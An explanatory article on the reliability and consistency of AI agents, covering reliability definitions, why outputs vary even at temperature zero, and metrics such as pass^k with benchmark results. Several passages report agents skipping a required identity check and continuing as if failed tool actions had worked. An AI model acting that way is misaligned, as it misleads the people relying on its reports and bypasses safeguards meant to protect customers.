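# How reliable and consistent AI agents are, and whether they are fit for safety-critical use

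## What reliability means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, search the web and update business records. An agent's reliability is, roughly, how far people can count on it to do such work correctly and consistently in the conditions where they use it. Reliability engineering has long supplied methods for aircraft, nuclear plants and telephone networks. Research on language models is much younger and has mostly reported only accuracy, the share of tasks a model solves.

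### One request, step by step

An airline might use an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that the airline cancelled her flight and asks for her money back. The program around the model, called the scaffold, gives the model her message, the refund policy, and a list of tools, such as one for looking up bookings and one for issuing refunds. The model outputs a tool call to look up the booking. The scaffold executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then outputs another call or a reply to the customer, and the loop continues until the request is closed. One complete attempt at handling a request is called a run.

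*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on safeguards for agents, describes the same loop and distinguishes two kinds of agent by the scope of their work. A domain-specific agent, like the airline's, has only the tools needed for its domain. A general-purpose agent may see a computer's screen and control the keyboard and mouse, and users can ask it to do almost anything.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends a run by saying it has booked a flight. The run succeeded if a reservation exists in the airline's database, regardless of what the agent said.

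An AI agent may reach different outcomes when it handles the same request more than once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), gives the hypothetical example of a refund agent that approves a request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, although the wording and policy stay the same. Customers in identical circumstances would then get opposite answers, and the company could face complaints or legal claims.

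### The classical definition and what it presupposes

Engineers defined reliability precisely long before language models existed. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". A companion entry quantifies this as the probability of performing as required from time t₁ to time t₂, under given conditions. The interval can also be measured in other units, such as distance for a vehicle or operating cycles for a switch.

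A language model's reliability is often most naturally measured over a number of tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, defines it as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks drawn from the expected pattern of use. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of long tasks, uses task duration in place of time and counts both unfinished and degraded work as failure.

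All these versions require a definition of failure, a known pattern of use and a bounded set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of the three is well defined for today's agents.

John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, described a failure in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* as any departure of a system's behaviour from what its users need. A bug is a defect that may or may not cause a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, adds that a system can comply with its specification and still fail if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Agents are highly prone to this kind of failure because a request in ordinary language leaves most of the specification unwritten. In one of the Princeton examples, an airline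 agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered the booking reference. The caller is the account holder. A grader who looks only at the database would record a success, while an auditor who reads the whole run would record a breach that a thief could exploit next time.

Somebody must also be able to tell whether a failure occurred. Reliability engineers call the procedure for deciding this an oracle, and Zhao stresses that its verdict is distinct from the actual failure. Human raters disagree with one another, and language models used as judges have biases, for instance towards longer answers. The same difficulty arises in software without AI. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), recounts that the software meant to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain passed only 48% of its test cases. Reports counted the other 52%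 as failures, but for many of those tests nobody could determine whether the system had passed.

The pattern of use is called the operational profile, which describes the situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. In Musa's example of a telephone service that forwards calls, handling a fax call had a 17% share of the test plan, so engineers gave it 85 of their 500 test cases. He thought such figures were usually not hard to get, since a company has records of earlier products or has had to estimate demand for its business case.

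The profile matters because a fault causes a failure only when use triggers it. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

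One system can therefore be more reliable for some people than for others, because its chance of failure on the next task is an average over the kinds of task, weighted by how often each kind arises. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If those scores carried over to real work, a user with nine questions like the easier set for every one like the harder set could expect about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%.

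No one knows how often a general-purpose agent will face each kind of demand, because it may meet any web page, tool or instruction, including many that its developers never listed. These frequencies are easier to estimate for a narrow workflow. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems of several agents, describes a method in which an assessor sorts demands by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available, and estimates the frequency of each class from a log of past use. A short log does not justify a single confident estimate, so the method carries the uncertainty about usage into the result.

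Developers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly, such as highways in clear weather. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general-purpose models have no such domain, which makes their risks intractable to evaluate. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a generic vehicle for every domain. *Position* (2026) proposes that, for safe deployment, language-model agents should act only inside a certified domain, outside which no guarantee would hold. The domain's boundaries would include rules and permissions as well as physical limits. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but not be authorized to do so at certain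 hours.

Even a carefully drawn boundary shifts as websites change their layout, companies migrate their databases, and users find new things to ask for. The agent changes too. According to Zhao, the system being assessed includes the model's weights, its standing instructions, its filters and the way the provider routes requests, and a change to any of these can make earlier evidence less relevant.

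Rabanser and colleagues hold that the classical formula does not transfer directly to agents, and they offer measures of behaviour as a working substitute until a formal framework exists. Zhao maintains that the old concepts still apply and that only the modelling has become harder. In his worked example, the claim to be tested is that a customer-support model's probability of serious failure in one billing conversation, for a defined group of customers, is below a hypothetical threshold of 2.5%, with 95% confidence. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao's example is tightly limited. The model reads a restricted account summary and a set of policy documents, answers billing questions and cannot execute any action on an account. These limits make it possible to specify failure, use and conditions. An agent with a web browser and an open-ended task has no such limits,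 so a classical reliability figure for it would rest largely on guesses about its use.

### Accuracy and consistency

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency, the extent to which repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result. Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks twice. The first solves the same 60 tasks on every run and fails the same 40. The second has a 60% chance of success on each task in each run, so it also solves about 60 tasks per run. But it solves only about 36 tasks both times, fails about 16 both times, and solves the remaining 48 or so just once. Researchers have measures of consistency such as pass^k, the probability that all of k runs at a task succeed.

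How a company can deal with the failures depends on which kind of agent it has. Staff can learn which requests the steady agent cannot handle, then take those over or fix the cause. The erratic agent has no fixed set of requests that it fails, but a second attempt at a failed task will often succeed. Retrying helps only if someone can recognise the failure and the failed attempt did no damage. A refund paid to the wrong person, for example, may go unnoticed, and a second attempt would not recover the money.

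Consistency alone does not make an agent useful. An agent that fails every task on every run is perfectly consistent, and a brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas each day would be of little use. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, treats accuracy and consistency as two parts of guaranteed performance and calls for both in safety-critical systems.

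The distinction could fade as models improve, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would happen at perfect accuracy, but reply that even frontier models are still far from it on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that unpredictable failure would stop being an issue for agents working alone in high-stakes settings somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They present this range as their own judgement.

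### Four aspects of reliability

Consistency is one of four concerns that the Princeton researchers found repeatedly in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control.

Robustness is how well an agent maintains its performance when wording, tools or surroundings change but the task does not. For example, one customer may write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan", or a database may return its fields in a new order after an update. Predictability of failure is whether anyone can tell in advance which runs will go wrong, usually from the confidence the agent reports. If a code-reviewing agent reports 90% confidence but is right only 55% of the time, a team that relies on it to block changes will block many sound ones. Severity of harm is how much damage a failed run does. Two file-management agents might both complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally puts a document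 in the wrong folder while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the subject could be divided in other ways. They also use "reliability" more broadly than is traditional. The older broad term is dependability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Reliability, meaning continuity of correct service, is one of its attributes. The others are availability (readiness for service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences), integrity (absence of improper alterations) and maintainability. Electropedia's current entry for dependability has much the same structure.

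In those terms, consistency and robustness belong to reliability in the narrow sense, and severity of harm belongs to safety. Predictability of failure has no exact counterpart on the older list. The Princeton researchers leave out availability and maintainability because these depend more on the computers that serve the model than on how the agent behaves. In the recent literature, "agent reliability" therefore means roughly the part of dependability that concerns the agent's behaviour.

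Reliability is still not the same as safety. Frequent harmless errors make a system unreliable without making it dangerous. A reliable agent can also be unsafe, for example if it carries out a dangerous instruction correctly on every run. Khlaaf insists that safety engineering must address harm from a system that does exactly what its specification requires, as well as harm from failures.

### Safety-critical use, and who takes the action

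A use is safety-critical when failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment. Some definitions are broader. Knight also includes substantial economic loss, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes property damage, with automated vehicles, the power grid and surgical robots as examples. Under the narrower definition, a system that dispatches ambulances is safety-critical, but the refund agent is not, however much money it loses. London's ambulance service switched to computer-aided dispatch on a single day in October 1992. The system became almost unusable as demand rose, and Knight finds good reason to think the resulting delays caused deaths or injuries.

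Agents also differ in how much they do without a person. The refund agent could recommend a decision to a clerk, who then makes the change in the booking system. It could prepare the refund and issue it once the clerk confirms. Or it could act alone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability required should rise with this autonomy. When a person reviews the output before it takes effect, a bad suggestion is mostly a nuisance. They credit this review with the wide adoption of coding assistants that were far from dependable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

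That argument assumes that the reviewer catches the errors. Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some of the wrong answers that language models gave, particularly on difficult questions, where reviewers most need help. A system that only advises can also be safety-critical. Knight counts structural analysis software as safety-critical because, although it only informs engineers' designs, they assume that its results are correct, and an error could lead to a defective bridge. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission alerted holders of reactor licences to 150 reported errors in two programs of this type, and it did not know how the plants had used the programs in their safety analyses. The same concern applies to an agent that advises a structural engineer, and the engineer's signature adds protection only to the extent that the engineer checks the agent's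 work.

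## Why the same agent gives different results on the same task

An agent given the same refund request five times might approve it only three times. Part of this variation is deliberate, because most systems choose each piece of text partly at random. The rest comes from the computers that run the model and from the databases, websites and other tools that the agent consults.

### Random sampling and temperature

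A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands. Separate software, called the decoder, converts these scores into probabilities and usually picks one token at random according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

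A setting called temperature determines how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on variation in agents, work through the case of a refund agent with four possible next actions, each simplified to a single token.

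| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, in about one run in fifty, this agent would deny the request before looking at the order. A longer output is also more likely to include at least one lower-scoring token. If the highest-scoring token had a 99% chance at every step, a 200-token output would contain only highest-scoring tokens about 13% of the time.

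The decoder draws tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose whole output depends on a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, model, text and arithmetic, it draws the same tokens again, so random sampling is repeatable in principle. Some providers let customers set the seed, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that providers may promise only a best effort to repeat results, because the infrastructure behind the service can change.

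Another way to remove the randomness is to set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so most software treats this setting as a special case and always picks the highest-scoring token.

### Why output still varies at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, commercial services do not always return the same text for the same request. The underlying reason is that computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round the result of each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, adding 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ gives 0, and adding 0.1 then gives 0.1. But adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ first gives 10²⁰, because 0.1 is too small to change the rounded result, and adding −10²⁰ then gives 0.

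A model's scores depend on many sums, so adding the numbers in a different order can change the scores slightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found that a common explanation for why the order differs between runs is incomplete. The explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when Horace He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor for the article, the results were identical to the last bit.

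He traced the variation to the load on the server. Servers process many requests together in a batch to use the hardware efficiently, and the low-level routines, called kernels, divide up a sum differently depending on the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that requires the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, two processing units take half each and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, there is enough work to give each unit whole requests, and one unit adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The same request therefore receives slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, and the user cannot see how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference to the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher.

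To measure the effect, He asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

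*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on load in two small models run on the team's own hardware. The team sent the same request 20 times at temperature zero for each of 12 combinations of model, settings and prompt. When the server handled one request at a time, every combination gave 20 identical outputs. With other traffic on the server, four of the 12 combinations gave outputs that differed.

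Besides batching, an answer can change because many servers save the computation for text they have already processed and reuse it when the same text appears again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found this effect in experiments where every request ran alone. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

### The cost of deterministic inference

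To fix this, He wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. He measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with one improved kernel took 42.

Developers of serving software adopted the idea quickly. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the remaining loss of speed at about 34%. A rival program, vLLM, also has such a mode, but vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation page describes it as under active development and warns that it may slow the server.

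The loss can be much larger when only some requests need deterministic output. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used SGLang to serve 11 requests at once, at a total of 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415. They propose generating text normally, recomputing it in fixed-size blocks, and going back to the last matching token wherever the two versions differ. More than half of the requests in their tests needed no correction.

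The CoRun system instead pads every batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size while the model is generating, so that most of the standard kernels always add numbers in the same order. Zhao and colleagues report that it processes 15% to 324% more text in a given time than batch-invariant kernels. CoRun's guarantee holds only while the model, hardware, software and number format stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the kernels is not enough if the program that schedules requests or stores past computation passes them different inputs.

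Deterministic inference is possible, and it became cheaper to run during 2026. At the start of that year, Gond and colleagues observed that it was still used mainly for debugging and verification. A company that rents a model should not assume the output is deterministic unless the provider guarantees it.

### How the agent loop enlarges a small difference

A changed token may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but an agent's tokens also make up its tool calls. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects records with the status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries return different records, which the scaffold adds to the text. The model computes all its later scores from that text, so the two runs have different inputs from then on.

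A model's text output alone can diverge quickly. Gond and colleagues compared outputs that a model produced with and without batching. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched exactly, but the outputs had almost no matching stretches after the first mismatch.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines this process in coding agents. It draws on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two scaffolds. In one problem, the agent had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of the same agent at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and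 succeeded. The example does not prove that the early change in wording decided the outcome, because further numerical differences could have arisen later in either run.

Repeated runs of the same task usually diverge very early. For DeepSWE, a coding model, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature zero. For the general model Qwen3-32B, it was 9 at its recommended temperature and 32 at zero. Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off random sampling, delayed the divergence by a few dozen tokens in runs often thousands of tokens long.

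Different tokens can still lead to the same action, so other researchers have compared agents' actions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four agents 200 questions that required them to search for and combine facts, and ran each question ten times. With Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, the runs had diverged by the second step on about half of the questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, this happened on only 4% to 6%. Mehta suggests that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. Llama's accuracy was 72% on questions where its runs diverged early and 86% on the others, though hard questions may cause both early divergence and wrong answers. Across all four models, agreement at the second step predicted success little better than chance.

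Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call, so differences between runs could not come from the tools. Over 1,140 runs with six models, 60% of first differences appeared in the first two steps, but most tasks needed only two or three calls. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but filled in details differently, such as the search phrase or date format. Variation in the choice and order of tools predicted failure, but variation in these details did not. Vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, reduced agreement on the details by 28%.

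The loop therefore enlarges some differences and removes others, depending on how much variation the tool accepts. A contact search may find Alice whether or not the agent capitalizes her name. Bellibatlu and colleagues studied agents that place orders in simulated patient records, where such details matter more. At temperature 0.7, one model placed orders in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in 28 of those its five runs differed in a medical code, a recorded value or a dose. In three referral tasks, another model placed the referral on four runs out of five. On the fifth, it wrote a malformed request and repeated the mistake when it retried. These were small, compressed models that failed most of the tasks, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that the rates apply elsewhere. The test environment also reported success for some requests that a real records server would have rejected, so the agents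 had no chance to notice those errors and recover.

### Changes outside the model

The agent's environment can also change between runs. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that variable tool results can make two runs diverge even when the decoder is deterministic. A web page may show a new price, or someone may edit a database record. If a booking system that normally responds immediately takes too long, the scaffold may time out and return an error, and the agent may then try again or pass the case to a person.

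Some of this variation is desirable. An agent should give a different answer about a refund once the airline has reinstated the flight. Variation is a problem when its cause is irrelevant to the request, such as when a brief network delay leads the agent to refuse a valid claim.

A provider can also update the model, or change the hardware and software that run it, without telling the customer. Unlike the other sources of variation, such a change affects every later run. Ten runs on Monday might all give one result and ten on Tuesday another, so repeating a task many times in one afternoon would not reveal the difference.

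Customers may not know which settings are in force. Mehta requested a temperature of 0.7 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro through a cloud service and got identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs. The service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta also changed a second sampling setting. After that, Gemini averaged 3.2 different sequences in ten runs. An evaluator who missed the problem would have greatly overestimated the model's consistency.

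To find the source of a difference between runs, Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the whole run, including the exact text the model received and every tool result. Engineers can then replay the recorded tool results to the agent. If the runs still differ, the cause is in the model, the server or the scaffold.

### Whether determinism would make agents reliable

A deterministic agent would be easier to test and repair. Engineers could reproduce its failures at will, and an agent that passed a test would pass it again unless the system or its surroundings changed. Rabanser and colleagues point out that aviation regulators require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. But a deterministic agent can still give the same wrong output every time.

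Mehta also ran the agents five times each at temperature zero on 20 of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question, but answered only 85% and 75% correctly, the same as at temperature 0.7. Much of the error was systematic even with sampling. In the main experiment, Claude followed at most two different sequences in ten runs on 61% of the questions it got wrong by majority. Some of these answers were correct but in a form that the automatic scoring did not recognise, though most of those that Mehta checked were real mistakes.

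Fixing the seed has a similar weakness. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe five runs with the same seed as "one draw repeated". If that draw were the immediate denial in the refund example, which has a 2% chance, the customer would be denied on every attempt.

Temperature zero can also reduce accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE solved 31.4% of the software problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at zero with the same scaffold. The effect depends on the model. Devstral 2, a larger coding model, did about equally well at both temperatures tested, and Mehta reports that GPT-4o gained nine points at zero. Temperature zero also did not make the coding agents' overall scores steadier, as the spread between repeated evaluations stayed the same or grew in all six comparisons. The servers were not deterministic, so this result is evidence against relying on temperature zero alone,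 not against determinism. A deterministic server with a fixed seed could make results repeatable at the higher temperature, avoiding the loss of accuracy.

A fully deterministic agent would still lose the benefit of trying again, because it would repeat any failure unless someone changed the request, the seed or the environment. With its other scaffold, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts.

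Determinism also guarantees the same result only for requests that match to the last character. The model computes its scores from the whole text, so changing one word can change the scores. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters substantially shifted models' performance. *AgentDiff* (2026) used 1,800 runs of a mid-sized Qwen model to compare changes to the words that carry a request's meaning with changes to its presentation. The agent's first step stayed about equally close to the original under both kinds of change. From the second step on, its reasoning moved further from the original when the meaningful words had changed, but the extra disruption was small, at about 0.17 of a step.

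Customers rarely send identical messages, and their names, dates and booking references differ. Even a deterministic refund agent could pay one passenger and refuse another who was owed the same refund, because one wrote "you cancelled my flight" and the other wrote "my flight was cancelled".

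## Measuring whether repeated runs agree

Researchers measure consistency by running an agent on the same task several times and counting the successes. They usually report up to three figures. Pass@1, or accuracy, is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed.

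### Pass@k and pass^k

The steady and erratic agents from the earlier example both have 60% accuracy, but their pass@5 and pass^5 differ greatly. The steady agent scores 60% on both because extra runs don't change its results. If the erratic agent's runs are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, so its pass^5 is about 8%. The chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so its pass@5 is about 99%.

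Evaluators cannot observe these probabilities directly and have to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the paper that introduced pass^k, give the estimates for a task on which c of n runs succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The evaluator applies the formula to each task and averages the results over all tasks.

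The formulas are equivalent to checking every possible group of k runs. For the refund agent that approves a request in three of five attempts, the five runs form ten pairs. Three pairs contain two approvals, six contain one, and one contains none. If approval is correct, pass^2 is the share of pairs with two approvals, 3/10 or 30%, and pass@2 is the share with at least one, 9/10 or 90%.

Squaring the observed success rate would give 36% instead of 30%, and on average this method overstates consistency. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 60%, its true pass^2 is 36%. Over many batches of five runs, the squared rates would average 40.8%, while the estimates from the formula would average exactly 36%.

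Another shortcut is to raise the agent's overall accuracy to the power k. This is correct only if every task is equally hard for the agent. With k = 5, it gives 8% for both of the agents above, although the steady one's pass^5 is 60%. For a given accuracy, the true pass^k can lie anywhere between accuracy^k and the accuracy itself. The higher it is in that range, the more the agent's successes are concentrated on tasks that it solves every time.

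Pass@k comes from code generation, where automated tests can pick out a working program among several attempts. An agent that serves customers usually gets one attempt at each request. Pass^k is more useful for such an agent because it approximates the chance that the next k customers with the same request will all get the right result. It falls as k grows, so scores for different values of k are not comparable. It also combines accuracy with consistency, whereas the Princeton researchers score the consistency of outcomes separately.

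### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. A second language model plays a customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools that read and change a database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The grader compares the final database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the amount saved. The first version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

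The best agent on τ-bench in 2024, which used GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 in retail, the chance of solving a task in all eight runs, was below 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks fairly consistently. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so much of the variation probably came from differences in what the customer wrote. This means pass^k on τ-bench partly measures robustness to wording.

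These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a 2026 article on a newer version of the test, reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% accuracy on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Some of the early failures were also caused by errors in the test. According to Princeton's *Benchmark*, a results page for the airline tasks, 24 of the original 50 tasks have known problems such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies.

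The newer version is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 banking tasks in which the agent must search 698 documents for the bank's rules and for the names of some of the tools it needs. The highest accuracy in the tests was 25.5%, and the highest pass^4 was 13.4%. Searching was only part of the difficulty, because even when agents were given the necessary documents at the start, the best one reached 39.7% accuracy and a pass^4 of 26.8%.

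Sierra later tested GPT-5.5, which reached 37.4% accuracy and a pass^4 of 20.6%. That pass^4 is about 54% higher than the best earlier result, the 13.4% that Shi and colleagues obtained from GPT-5.2 with a different search method. Sierra compares it with the earlier 9.3% instead, and presents it as more than double. By the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed an accuracy of 51.3% for the leading model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, but gave no pass^k scores.

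The most extensive repeated tests of 2026 models use a benchmark that Microsoft researchers and colleagues built on similar principles. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. Microsoft's earlier article about the benchmark, *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, gives the pass^20 score for GPT-5.4.

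| Model | Accuracy | Pass^20 | Share of successful runs on tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% | 39% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column is pass^20 divided by accuracy. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same accuracy, but Claude succeeded on all 20 attempts for nearly twice as many tasks. Claude is closer to the steady agent in the example above. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to the erratic one, since it solved 89.4% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.9% every time.

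A newer model can do worse at this work. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 58.3%, lower than GPT-5.4's. Results also depend on the type of business. Claude Opus 5 solved 81% of the retail tasks but only 50% of the travel booking tasks. Across the models, about 80% of failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent did not recover from. In some of these runs, the agent continued as if the action had worked.

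### Tasks that an agent solves always, never or sometimes

Real agents fall somewhere between the steady agent and the erratic one. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate.

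METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success in every run, it would have had mixed results on about 97% of the tasks. Much of its failure was therefore systematic, so repeated attempts would have helped with only some of the tasks.

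Six successful runs, however, are weak evidence that an agent always solves a task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 53% chance of passing all six runs, so GPT-5 may occasionally fail some of the tasks it solved every time.

Microsoft's tests of GPT-5.4 found mixed results on a much larger share of tasks than METR's tests did. Over 20 runs per task, the agent solved 128 of the 507 office tasks every time, never solved 45, and solved the other 334 (66%) in some runs but not others. The extra runs explain only part of the difference from METR's results, because the tasks and models also differed.

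### Different routes to the same result

Two runs can take different actions and still do the job equally well. In Microsoft's example, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. One run might open the support ticket before the booking, another might skip an unnecessary look at the guest's profile, and a third might repeat a lookup after a temporary error. A test that required one exact sequence of tool calls would fail at least two of these runs. Microsoft's test instead checks whether the booking contains the request and whether the ticket is closed with the right explanation.

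The order of actions matters when one action affects another. In one of the banking tasks that Shi and colleagues describe, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order the customer listed them can get the increase rejected.

The steps an agent takes also matter when policy requires some of them, such as the identity check that the airline agent skipped. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can likewise pass an agent that processed a return without the customer's confirmation. A test that checks only the outcome needs a separate check for required steps.

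Yagubyan's tests with simulated tools help show which differences between runs are warning signs. The tests covered 19 tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar and emailing everyone affected by a clash. Each model ran each task ten times, and Yagubyan scored the agreement between runs in two ways.

Tool sequence similarity compares the names of the tools in two runs. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run searches email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another omits the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Argument consistency compares the details the agent enters at each step. It divides the number of details two calls share by the number of distinct details across both. If two calls create an event with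 the same date and time but different titles, they share two of four distinct details and score 0.5. The study averages both scores over all pairs of runs.

The average similarity of tool sequences was 0.87, and the average consistency of arguments was 0.69. Yagubyan divided the combinations of model and task into those with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 and those below it. Runs in the more consistent group were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% in the other. The gap was 0.81 standard deviations (Cohen's d), just above the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. Argument consistency had a correlation of only 0.12 with correctness, which was not statistically significant.

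Part of this contrast comes from how Yagubyan scored the runs. A run counted as correct only if the agent used every required tool, so omitting one lowered both the similarity score and the correctness score. The checks on arguments were more lenient. For example, they accepted any capitalization of "Alice", and for some vague requests they accepted any call to the right tool. The study therefore gives good reason to investigate runs that use unusual tools, but only weak evidence that differences in arguments are safe in general, since in the simulated patient records that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, a different argument could mean a different dose.

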